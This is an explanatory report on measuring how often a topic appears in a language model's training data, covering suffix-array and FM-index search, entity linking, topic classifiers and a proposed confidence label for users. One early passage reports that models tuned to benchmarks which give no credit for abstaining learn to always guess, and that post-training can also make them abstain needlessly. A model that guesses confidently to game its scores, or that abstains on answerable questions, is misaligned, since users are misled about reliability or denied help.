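# Estimating how often a topic appears in a language model's training data, and showing this to users

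## What the proposal is and what it assumes

A large language model is a program that learns to generate text by training on a very large body of existing text. It tends to answer less reliably on subjects that were rare in that text, and users cannot see which subjects those were. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the title of Albert Einstein's doctoral dissertation, and then for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Both replies sound equally confident and include a title, a university and a year. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models seldom get Einstein's title wrong. When they asked three popular chatbots about Kalai's dissertation in May 2025, each gave a different title and university, and none gave the correct title or year. None of the chatbots had searched the web. Newer ones may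 do better on this question, partly because the paper has made the dissertation less obscure.

One proposed remedy is for the interface to show, next to each answer, how much of the training data concerned the answer's subject. This quantity, known as topic frequency, can be a number of mentions, a number of documents or a share of the whole corpus.

### From training text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, can be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Developers train the model in two main stages. During pretraining, they feed it a corpus, now usually trillions of tokens long, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) so that it predicts each next token a little better. During post-training, they refine the resulting base model using chosen examples and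 reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information, so a count of topic frequency normally means a count in the pretraining corpus.

Pretraining partly explains why the two replies about dissertations sound alike. A web corpus contains many sentences about who wrote which dissertation, where and when. All of them help the model learn the pattern, but only the few that name Kalai contain the fact. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the mechanism. A fact's expected adjustment to the weights is proportional to its probability in the corpus, and adjustments from more common material often overwrite it. For a rare fact, the model can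 reach a lower training error by giving a likely generic continuation than the true one.

Post-training does not reliably fix this. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model optimised for these tests does best by always guessing. Badhe and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which post-training makes models hedge or abstain on obscure questions. These opposing effects make the tone of an answer a poor guide to whether it is right.

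A small fraction of the facts in web text occur very often, and the great majority occur rarely. Researchers call that majority the long tail, but they have no agreed boundary for it. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering long-tail questions, counts a question as long-tail if its subject entity occurs fewer than τ times, where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Badhe and colleagues use a broader definition that includes minority languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialist fields such as rare diseases or local court procedure, and periods of history that few people now write about.

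All of this concerns answers that the model produces from its weights alone, but many products add tools such as web search. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When such a system runs a search and gives the model the retrieved pages, the quality of the answer depends largely on those pages and on how well the model uses them. One good page may then be enough for an excellent answer on a subject that barely appears in the training data. Topic frequency is relevant to the part of an answer that comes from the weights, and users often cannot tell how large that part is.

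### Distribution shift and thin coverage

The technical name for a mismatch between training and use is distribution shift. Let x stand for an input, such as a question. Let p_train(x) be the probability of x in the training data, and p_use(x) its probability among the inputs that people actually give the model. There is distribution shift whenever p_train and p_use differ. If e(x) is the model's chance of error on x, then its average error in use is

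error in use = Σ p_use(x) · e(x), summed over all inputs x.

A test on questions that resemble the training data measures the same sum with p_train in place of p_use. The two results can differ greatly for the same model. For example, suppose a hypothetical model errs on 2% of questions about common subjects and 40% of questions about rare ones. Its average error is about 2.4% if rare subjects make up 1% of the test, but 9.6% if they make up 20% of what users ask. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats this kind of risk as a property of deployment and not of training alone. According to the work, broad pretraining often helps, but users' inputs still don't exactly match the training mixture, because they include new laws, new software interfaces and new styles of prompt.

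A shift can involve inputs that were absent from the training data, with p_train(x) = 0, or inputs that were only rare in it. Older work on image classifiers often dealt with absent inputs. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, still defines one of its two kinds of shift as a test containing only categories that had zero probability in training.

When a language model has been trained on much of the web, it is hard to find anything completely absent from its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to use a toy case to get inputs that a model had certainly never seen. It trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typing errors, and then put typing errors into the test inputs. Web-scale image collections pose the same difficulty. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem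 from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined a model trained on LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images. Some of those images were closer to standard test images than anything in ImageNet, the smaller collection that researchers had long relied on. The model was more accurate on test images that had a close neighbour in the training set, although similarity did not fully explain its performance.

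Almost any long question is new as an exact string, so the frequency of that string is close to useless as a warning. The relevant quantity is how much training text is on the same subject or close in meaning. For a web-trained model, the usual problem is therefore that some such text exists, but not much. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) supports treating this as a matter of degree, since it places unseen and rarely seen inputs together at the weakly learned end of a single scale of familiarity. But *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to a different language or to highly specialised jargon.

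Two exceptions matter for a frequency display. Events that happened after the developers collected the corpus are absent from it, even if they have since become famous. A question can also combine familiar subjects in an unfamiliar way. Kalai and colleagues mention the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlikely in the training data and may cause some models to answer wrongly. Users could not tell this from a count for feathers or for lead.

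### Trust that matches reliability

The display is meant to change what people do with an answer, and research on automation has terms for this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the observable act of taking its advice. A person can distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, make a similar distinction for machines in general between misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting what it can do.

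| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Some experimenters use a stricter version in which the participant decides first and then sees the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which over-reliance occurs only when someone abandons a correct decision for wrong advice. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it fits chatbot use less well, since many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

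UC Irvine (2025), announcing a study by its researchers, reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. That study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), concerns two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

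A warning is worth having only if it mostly flags wrong answers. Otherwise, a display could close the calibration gap and still do harm. If a user accepts 100 answers and 80 are right, there are 20 cases of over-reliance. If a warning instead leads the user to reject 20 of those answers at random, the user accepts 80% of answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, which looks like perfect calibration. But on average the warning has removed only 4 cases of over-reliance and created 16 of under-reliance.

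### The density label

At the end of 2025, an aerospace engineer who posts as Jadair proposed a version of such a warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Engineers cannot test every combination of loads before a first flight, so they rely on models they know are approximate, and they state where each model holds. Jadair's example is an aerodynamic model that agrees with wind-tunnel data to within 5% for speeds from Mach 0.7 to 0.85 and angles of attack from −5° to +10°. The model is "anchored" within those bounds, and an engineer who uses it beyond them is extrapolating and treats the results with more caution. Language models come with no comparable statement, and Jadair found that this made them hard to use in work where a single failure can be catastrophic.

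The first part of the proposal is a label for training density, Jadair's term for how well the training data covers the topic of a query. Common questions about Python programming or popular historical events would get a "high" label and a confidence of 95%, meaning a 95% probability that the answer is correct. Moderately covered topics would get 66%. Niche technical fields, recent developments and uncommon combinations of languages would get a "low" label and 33%. Jadair says the numbers are illustrative and not rigorously derived.

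Density was only one of three signals in Jadair's proposal. The other two were whether the specific question lies close to training data or requires extrapolation, and whether the answer stays the same when the user rephrases the prompt. Jadair multiplies the three confidences into one score. An example in the post shows why density alone would mislead. A user lists some symptoms and asks whether they mean Lyme disease. The topic gets the top density label because there is a lot of medical writing about Lyme disease, but Jadair rates the model's coverage of that person's particular symptoms as poor. Jadair also concedes that density does not capture data quality, conflicts between sources or bias towards certain periods, and offers it as a first approximation. Jadair later tested some of these ideas informally in *A Black Box Procedure for LLM Confidence*.

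The engineering analogy is limited because training density describes what went into a language model and can be estimated without checking any of its answers. The bounds on the aerodynamic model show where someone compared its output with measurements, and the 5% comes from that comparison. A label of "high density, 95%" therefore looks like a validated range even if nobody has tested the language model's accuracy. To justify the 95%, someone would have to ask the model many questions at each level of density and count how many it got right.

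The idea of giving users such instruments predates the post. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) observed that cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, and argued that chatbots should have dashboards too. Their dashboards would show the network's internal state rather than a count of its training data. For example, they could show whether the system is currently producing fiction or fact, or what age and gender it has inferred for the user. Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested" and had run no user studies. They thought only extensive experimentation would show which readings help people, and this also applies to a density label.

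### Three links

The proposal depends on a chain of three links: measurement, prediction and use.

The proposal first requires measuring how much of the training data concerns a given topic. That needs a rule for what counts as the same topic, since one subject can have many names and different subjects can share a name. It also needs access to the corpus or a good substitute, but Bengio and colleagues note that the public knows little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

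The proposal also assumes that the figure predicts whether an answer is right. There are good reasons to expect some relationship. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in pretraining data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on hallucination rates for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. But both claims are about rates over many questions, while a label applies to one answer. Even when the trend is strong on average, a great many individual answers can go against it.

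To be useful, even an accurate label would have to lead users to accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones, without causing as many new mistakes of the opposite kind. It would also have to add to what users could already guess. Someone who asks about an eighteenth-century village court probably suspects that the training data contained little about it, so a "low density" label would add almost nothing. The label is most useful when a topic is rarer or more common in the training data than the user would guess.

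## Counting words and phrases in a training corpus

The most direct way to measure topic frequency is to count how often a word or phrase occurs in the corpus. A program can read the whole corpus and add one at every match, as the search command grep does. This is practical for a folder of documents but too slow for a modern corpus. The corpus of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers have published all its training data, contains 7.4 trillion tokens in about 27 terabytes, according to Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. At one gigabyte per second, a single pass over it takes seven and a half hours, and a frequency display would need a new pass for every name a user asked about.

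Another option is to count every n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) in advance and store the counts in a table, so that each query is only a lookup. But most long runs of tokens are unique, and the table grows almost exponentially with n. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) put the size of a table of 5-grams alone at 28 TB for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Earlier tables usually stopped at five tokens and left out the less frequent n-grams, so they are a poor basis for warning users about rare topics.

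An index avoids both problems by storing the corpus in an order that lets later searches skip almost all of it. Building the index requires processing the corpus only once.

### How a suffix array works

The index behind several of the tools in this field is a suffix array. It is easiest to understand by building one for a tiny corpus, such as these seven words:

the duke met the duke of york

Number the words from 1 to 7. A suffix is the text from one of these positions to the end, so there are seven suffixes. Sort them alphabetically:

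| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | duke met the duke of york |
| 2 | 5 | duke of york |
| 3 | 3 | met the duke of york |
| 4 | 6 | of york |
| 5 | 1 | the duke met the duke of york |
| 6 | 4 | the duke of york |
| 7 | 7 | york |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7. It doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because each number gives the position in the original text where a suffix begins.

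Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase in neighbouring rows, so we can count "the duke" by finding the first and last rows that begin with it. A binary search finds the first by repeatedly checking the middle of the rows that remain. Row 4, "of york", comes before "the duke" alphabetically, so the first match must be in rows 5 to 7. The middle row, row 6, matches, but an earlier row might match too. Row 5 does, so it is the first match. A second binary search finds the last match. Row 4 is too early, row 6 matches and row 7 is too late, so the last match is row 6. The count is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, and the pointers in those rows show that the phrase begins at words 1 and 4.

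This saves almost nothing with seven words, but each check halves the number of remaining rows, so a search of N rows takes about log₂ N checks, or 20 for a million tokens and 40 for a trillion. Longer phrases take longer to compare with a suffix. For a phrase of length L, the total time is O(L + log N), meaning that it grows no faster than L plus the logarithm of N. The array needs extra storage, with one pointer for every token in the corpus.

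### Infini-gram

Liu and colleagues built infini-gram, an engine that applies this method to trillions of tokens. It sorts tokens instead of words and can count a run of any length. Each token takes two bytes and each pointer takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 TB, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. Building a suffix array requires holding the text in memory, so the developers split a large corpus into pieces called shards and index each separately. The engine then searches every shard and adds up the counts.

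The finished index stays on disk, and a count takes about 20 milliseconds on average. The length of the phrase makes little difference. On RedPajama, Liu and colleagues measured 9 milliseconds for a single token and 19 for a sequence of 1,000. Most of the time is spent reading from the disk. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, a 2025 account by infini-gram's developer, says the two binary searches take about 80 reads. The engine speeds up the searches by fetching entries in advance that might be needed up to three steps later.

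Each match points to a position in the text, so infini-gram can also show the documents that contain a phrase. In one example from the paper, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appear 42 times in the corpus, and the next word is always "Approach", which completes the title of a textbook. OLMoTrace uses the same engine to link a model's output to matching training text.

Users can also join phrases with AND and OR. The query "(natural language processing OR artificial intelligence) AND (deep learning OR machine learning)" returns documents that contain at least one phrase from each bracketed group. OR is useful for a subject with several names. AND can help separate subjects that share a name, since the user can require a second word that usually occurs with only one of them.

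Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt used infini-gram to index OLMo 3's corpus for a study of how models judge popularity. The index took up about 50 TB in 128 shards, and building it took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, or 112 machine-days. Scaling up from the RedPajama build would suggest about 11 machine-days, on a machine with fewer processors, so the build time probably depends heavily on the hardware and how people set it up. The index only has to be built once, and a developer who has already paid to train a model of this size could afford it. Each count afterwards would be fast enough to appear alongside an answer.

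### A compressed index

Suffix arrays become expensive to store for the largest collections. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most pretraining corpora, contains about 1,000 TB of text. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that cloud storage for a suffix array of all this text would cost $560,000 a month.

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller structure called the FM-index, which is common in bioinformatics. It works on characters, so a single word can illustrate it. For "banana", we add $ to mark the end and sort the suffixes as before. We then write down the character that comes just before each suffix in the word. The longest suffix is the full word, which has nothing before it, so we write $.

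| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | a |
| 2 | a$ | n |
| 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | na$ | a |
| 7 | nana$ | a |

The last column, read downwards, is "annb$aa". This rearrangement is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the word. It can be searched because the first n in this column is the n that starts the first suffix beginning with n, the second n starts the second such suffix, and so on for every character.

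To count "ana", the engine works backwards from its last letter. The suffixes beginning with "a" are in rows 2 to 4. Two of them have an "n" before them. These are the first and second "n" in the column, so they lead to the first and second suffixes beginning with "n", in rows 6 and 7. Both of those suffixes begin with "na" and have an "a" before them. These are the second and third "a" in the column, so they lead to the second and third suffixes beginning with "a", in rows 3 and 4. Both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice.

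The search uses only the last column and the number of times each character occurs. The engine can also rebuild the original text from the column, so it does not need to keep a separate copy. The column compresses well because common characters can have short codes. For web text, it needs about 2.1 bits per character instead of the usual 8, or 26% of the size of the corpus. To locate a match in the text, the engine also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array and steps back through the text until it reaches a stored position. With these entries and a similar table for rebuilding text, the whole index is 44% of the size of the corpus.

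Xu and colleagues compare the FM-index with a standard suffix array over individual characters, which would be about 14 times larger. Infini-gram's index is smaller than that array because it works on tokens. At the same 44%, the FM-index for OLMo 3's corpus would take about 12 TB, roughly a quarter of the 50 TB that infini-gram needed.

The disadvantage is that searches are slow, because the engine has to process the query one character at a time. On DCLM-baseline, a 17 TB corpus of filtered web text, Xu and colleagues measured 0.9 seconds for a query of 20 characters, which would be acceptable for looking up a name, and 25 seconds for one of 1,000. Rebuilding a document of 3,000 characters took 4.5 seconds, while infini-gram can retrieve one in milliseconds. Queries with AND are impractical, because the engine would have to find the position of every match for each phrase.

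Both engines had public websites in mid-2025 where anyone could search several open corpora. Infini-gram's website covered Dolma (a corpus that OLMo's developers assembled), RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Infini-gram also had an interface for other programs, which had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025. Infini-gram mini's website covered 45.6 TB of text: the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl releases from January to March 2025. A count from one of these corpora shows how often a topic appears in a model's training data only if the developers trained the model on that corpus.

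### Earlier search tools

Researchers had built ways to inspect training corpora before infini-gram, though mostly for purposes other than warning users. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for searching the 1.6 TB corpus behind BLOOM, a multilingual language model. The tool combines a suffix array for exact phrases with a "fuzzy" search that ranks passages by relevance. The fuzzy search helps people find text on a subject when they don't know its exact wording, but the ranked list doesn't show how often the subject appears.

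*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes a small record of a training corpus that developers can publish even when they cannot share the text. The record is a Bloom filter, which maps each string to a few positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. To check a new string, the program tests whether all of its bits are on. The filter never misses a string that it has stored, but for the Pile it wrongly reported about one in 1,000 strings that it had not stored as present. It took up 27 gigabytes, 3% of the size of the corpus. The filter can show whether text is present, but not how often it appears. It also stores separate blocks of 50 characters, so a query is only certain to contain a whole block if it is at least 99 characters long, which is far longer than a person's name.

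Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues applied the same tools to ten corpora so that people could compare them (*What's In My Big Data?*, 2023). They searched the corpora with Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores a list of the documents containing each word, so they could easily count the documents that mention a term. Their measurements of document length and duplication also show why two reasonable ways of counting can give very different results.

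The early tool most similar to the density label was *Snoopy*, an online interface by Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues (2022). They counted how often words occurred in the Pile and how often pairs of words occurred within five words of each other. They then plotted these counts against the accuracy of three models trained on the Pile, using questions from more than 20 benchmarks. A researcher could open a test question and see its words coloured by frequency, with common words in red and rare ones in blue.

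Snoopy was a research tool that showed accuracy on questions with known answers. It would have been poor at warning users about rare topics, because Razeghi and colleagues discarded every word that occurred fewer than 100 times to save memory. They also counted single words and pairs, so a rarely mentioned person with a common first name and surname could seem to be mentioned often.

### What a raw count misses

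A search engine counts strings, and the same subject can appear as many different strings. Infini-gram mini treats "Lyme disease" and "lyme disease" as different queries, and neither count includes misspellings. One fix is to make the text uniform before indexing it. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper about a model for writing code, describes an index that converts everything to lower case and replaces accented letters with plain ones. But lower case also turns "US" into "us" and "Polish" into "polish". *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how Elasticsearch can keep both versions, so the person searching can choose between them. With an exact index, the person can also search for each spelling separately and add the counts.

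Adding the counts for two names counts some mentions twice when one name contains the other. For example, every occurrence of "United States of America" is also an occurrence of "United States". Mozafari and colleagues used infini-gram to handle such overlaps.

They also had to handle ambiguous names. Wikidata, a public database of entities, lists "us" as an alias of the United States, and counting it would have added every sentence containing the pronoun. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to keep only aliases that refer to a single entity, which prevents many false matches but also removes some real mentions. Full names can be ambiguous too. Piktus and colleagues found 231 references to the "death of Queen Elizabeth" in the ROOTS corpus, but all concerned Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. The corpus did not cover Elizabeth II's death in 2022, so the count would have misled a user asking about it.

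Showing some matching text makes such errors easier to notice. The system in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which searches a large web corpus for problematic content, returns short extracts as well as the number of matches. A person can read a few extracts, but a display that shows a number for every question would need an automatic way to tell the meanings apart.

The result also depends on whether one counts mentions or documents. The Pile and RedPajama both contain an encyclopaedia of the social and behavioural sciences as a single document of 28 million tokens. Liu and colleagues give an average of 857 tokens per document for the corpora they indexed. Suppose the encyclopaedia mentions an economist 300 times and 20 web pages mention her once each. She then has 320 mentions but appears in only 21 documents. Counting mentions makes her look well covered even though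 nearly all of them are in one book, while counting documents gives the whole encyclopaedia the same weight as a web page that mentions her in passing. Both counts are correct, so a display would need a label showing which one it uses.

Copies of the same text inflate both figures. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about 50% in RedPajama were duplicates, using a test that only detects identical text. To measure how many independent sources discuss a subject, it makes sense to count a press release once even if 500 websites reprinted it. But the model may have trained on all 500 copies, and each one would have adjusted its weights. Copies that differ by a few words raise the same issue and are harder to find.

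The count also has to come from the final, cleaned version of the corpus. For OLMo 3, infini-gram's developer removed repeated passages from a Common Crawl dataset that had already been checked for identical documents, which cut the text by 14%. Searching the earlier version would overcount topics, especially the subjects of widely copied pages.

### Corpus count and exposure

Even a perfect count of the final corpus does not show how often the model met a subject during training. Developers often consider some sources more valuable than others and have the model read them several times. The number of occurrences in the files is the corpus count. Exposure is the number of times the model met the item during training:

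exposure = Σ (mentions in a source × number of passes over that source), summed over all sources.

Consider a hypothetical corpus made up of web pages and an encyclopaedia. The model reads the web pages once and the encyclopaedia four times.

| Subject | Mentions in web pages | Mentions in encyclopaedia | Corpus count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 + 4 × 10 = 130 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 + 4 × 80 = 340 |
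| C | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 + 4 × 0 = 200 |

Subjects A and B have the same corpus count, but B appeared in training more than two and a half times as often. Subject C has the highest corpus count but lower exposure than B. Dividing a subject's exposure by the total number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, gives its exposure as a share.

Marone and Van Durme report that the Pile, for example, contains 825 gibibytes of documents, but its creators repeated some sources to give them more weight and distributed 1,254 gibibytes of text. Elazar and colleagues attribute the Pile's high rate of duplication to these extra copies. Because the copies are in the distributed files, an index of those files counts what a model reads in one pass over them. Removing the duplicates first would make the count describe the underlying collection instead of what the model read.

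Training can also use only part of a source. Multiplying the source's count by the fraction used then gives only an estimate, because the unused part may contain more or fewer mentions than average. *Pythia* (2023) describes a more exact method for a family of models with checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The method counts terms only in the data that each checkpoint had processed. This requires a record of the training data and its order, which outsiders rarely have.

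When developers publish the number of passes over each source, exposure is simple to calculate. Infini-gram can keep a separate index for each source, so one can multiply each source's count by its number of passes and add the results. Mozafari and colleagues, however, use "pretraining exposure" to mean what this report calls the corpus count.

For a display that only distinguishes common subjects from rare ones, this correction will often matter less than matching the name correctly. In the example above, exposure is at most four times the corpus count. A subject with three mentions, all in the encyclopaedia, has an exposure of 12 and is still rare. Mistaking the pronoun "us" for the United States could add millions to that country's count.

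## Counting topics rather than words

A user who asks about Lyme disease would want to know how much of the corpus is about the disease, which can differ greatly from how often its name appears.

Lyme disease is an infection people catch from ticks. Doctors also call it Lyme borreliosis, and patients often shorten it to "Lyme", which is also the name of a town in Connecticut. Counting the phrase "Lyme disease" therefore misses a medical paper that uses only "borreliosis". Counting the other names too would include the paper, but not a forum post by someone who describes a ring-shaped rash after a tick bite and never finds out what it was. The count also includes pages with almost no information about the disease, such as a campsite's advice to check for ticks or an interview with a singer who once had it. Even two sentences about the same fact may share no words, such as "antibiotics cure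 most cases" and "patients usually recover after a course of doxycycline".

Researchers have tried to count topics by identifying the entities in each document, by sorting whole documents into categories, and by measuring how close in meaning the training text is to a question.

### Entity linking

An entity linker is a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a catalogue such as Wikidata. It uses the surrounding words to choose between entries, so it can link "Lyme" to the disease in a sentence about ticks and to the town in a sentence about a council meeting. Different names for the disease link to the same entry, so they add to the same count.

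Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used an entity linker to count the documents relevant to a question. A document can mention Dante many times without giving his birthplace, so they looked for two entities together. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document is one that contains both Dante and Florence. This relies on earlier evidence that a text which mentions both halves of a fact often states the fact as well. Their method has four steps:

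1. Run a linker, DBpedia Spotlight, on every document in the corpus, and store a list of the documents in which each entity appears.
2. Run the same linker on each test question joined to all its accepted answers, which made the linking more accurate.
3. Choose the entity that appears most often among the accepted answers, then the entity in the question that shares the most documents with it.
4. Count the documents that appear on both entities' lists.

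Suppose Lyme disease appears in documents 3, 8, 15 and 21, and Willy Burgdorfer, who discovered the bacterium that causes it, appears in documents 8, 21 and 40. The count for a question about who discovered the bacterium is then 2, because both entities appear in documents 8 and 21. Counting either entity alone is simpler, but Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts did not track accuracy when the two entities in a question appeared together in fewer than five documents.

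To check the method, the researchers took 300 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and, for each, read one document that the method had counted as relevant. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. A count of 100 might therefore include only about 33 documents that answer the question. The check also couldn't measure how many relevant documents the method had missed.

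These errors matter more when a display shows a count for a single question than when researchers average over thousands. The method also needs the correct answer, which a display would not have. The display could use the model's answer instead, but a high count would then show only that two entities often appear together. Dante died in Ravenna, so many documents mention both. If a model wrongly gave Ravenna as his birthplace, the count would make the answer look well supported.

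A count of zero is also hard to interpret. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because the likely cause was a linking error. That was reasonable for their study, but zero would be the most important count for a user, and the display could not show whether the fact was absent from the training data or the linker had missed it.

Linkers also make more mistakes on rare entities, which a display most needs to identify. *LLMAEL* (2024) attributes this to linkers having little training data on them, and *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) describes the same weakness with ambiguous and obscure names. If a linker confuses an obscure person with a famous namesake in the corpus, the obscure person's count falls, but the display would still label them rare. The same mistake in the user's question is worse, because the display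 would show the famous person's count.

*LLMAEL* reduced the problem by having a language model write extra context for the linker, which improved accuracy on rare entities. Doing this for every document would add a lot of computation to an already large job. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks to link 2.1 TB of text on a machine with 128 processor cores. At that speed, the same machine would need about 39 weeks to link OLMo 3's 27 TB. The 16 larger machines that Mozafari and colleagues used to index that corpus could link it in about six days if their cores were equally fast.

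### Alias lists and key phrases

Adding up the string counts for an entity's names takes less computation than entity linking. Mozafari and colleagues did this with the aliases that GPT-4.1 classified as unambiguous. Such a filter keeps or removes a name across the whole corpus, whereas a linker resolves each occurrence separately. For Lyme disease, a strict filter has to remove "Lyme" because it is also the name of a town, so the count misses every sentence like "she caught Lyme on holiday". Keeping the alias would add every page about the town. The filter is also limited by the information GPT-4.1 has, so it may keep an obscure person's name even though someone else shares it.

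Linkers and alias lists need a catalogue entry for the subject. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) point out that methods based on named entities are poorly suited to questions such as who said "I think, therefore I am". They used GPT-4o to extract key phrases from each question, including paraphrases. For a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, the phrases included "Communist Manifesto" and "authors of Communist Manifesto". They then counted each phrase in the corpus with a suffix array, allowing for differences in capitalisation and spacing, and averaged the counts.

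The average can hide the rare part of a question. If one phrase occurs a million times and another ten times, the average is 500,005, even though the second phrase may be the one that matters. A display could show the lowest count instead, but an unusual paraphrase would then make a common subject look rare.

### Sorting documents by subject

A classifier can use the full text of a document to assign it to a subject. It could put the forum post about the rash under health even though the post never names a disease.

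In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe WebOrganizer, a system that sorts web pages into 24 topics. They drafted a list of topics after reviewing existing web directories, then refined it by checking how a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, applied it to sample pages. Labelling a whole corpus with that model would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so they trained a model with only 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained this model first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the 405B model, and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

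Entertainment was the largest topic, with 8.1% of the corpus, followed by politics with 7.9%. Health made up 6.5%, science and technology 4.1%, and adult content, the smallest topic, 1.1%. These topics are too broad to help someone asking about Lyme disease, because health also includes mental health, nutrition and veterinary science. Each page also gets only one label, so a travel guide with a thorough chapter on ticks counts entirely as travel.

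The shares also depend on how developers filter the corpus. Wettig and colleagues calculated that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects educational pages, would raise health's share from 6.5% to 14.3% and cut entertainment's from 8.1% to 1.6%.

In a test on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small model chose the same topic 93.5% of the time on average, and 87.1% of the time for the topic with the lowest agreement. The test left out the other 14% of pages in the test set, which were probably harder. It measured agreement between the two models, so it would not reveal mistakes they share.

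*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels 23.6 billion web documents with much finer categories. Its codes come from a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. The first digit gives one of ten broad subjects, and each further digit narrows it. For example, 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A document can have a second code if it fits two subjects. The researchers used the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to label about 100 million documents, then trained a model with half a billion parameters on a sample of these labels. Running the smaller model on the full collection took about 90,000 GPU-hours.

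Labels become less reliable as subjects get narrower. Hojel and colleagues compared their model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents, using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average score was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the first two and 0.63 for all three. The test was generous, since it counted two models as agreeing if they had even one code in common. Even three digits are not enough to identify Lyme disease, because 616 in the Dewey system covers diseases in general.

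### Correcting for classifier error

A researcher could train a classifier just to find documents about Lyme disease. But when a topic is rare, even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong count.

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of documents on the topic that it labels correctly, and specificity is the fraction of other documents that it correctly leaves out. The share of documents that it labels as on-topic is therefore

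observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

The second part of the sum comes from false alarms. Rearranging the equation gives the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 documents are about the topic, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

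| | Labelled as on-topic | Not labelled as on-topic |
|---|---|---|
| **100 documents on the topic** | 90 | 10 |
| **999,900 other documents** | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The classifier flags about 1,090 documents, but only 90 of them are about the topic. The raw count is almost 11 times the true number. The formula corrects this: (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) is about 0.0001, or 100 documents in a million.

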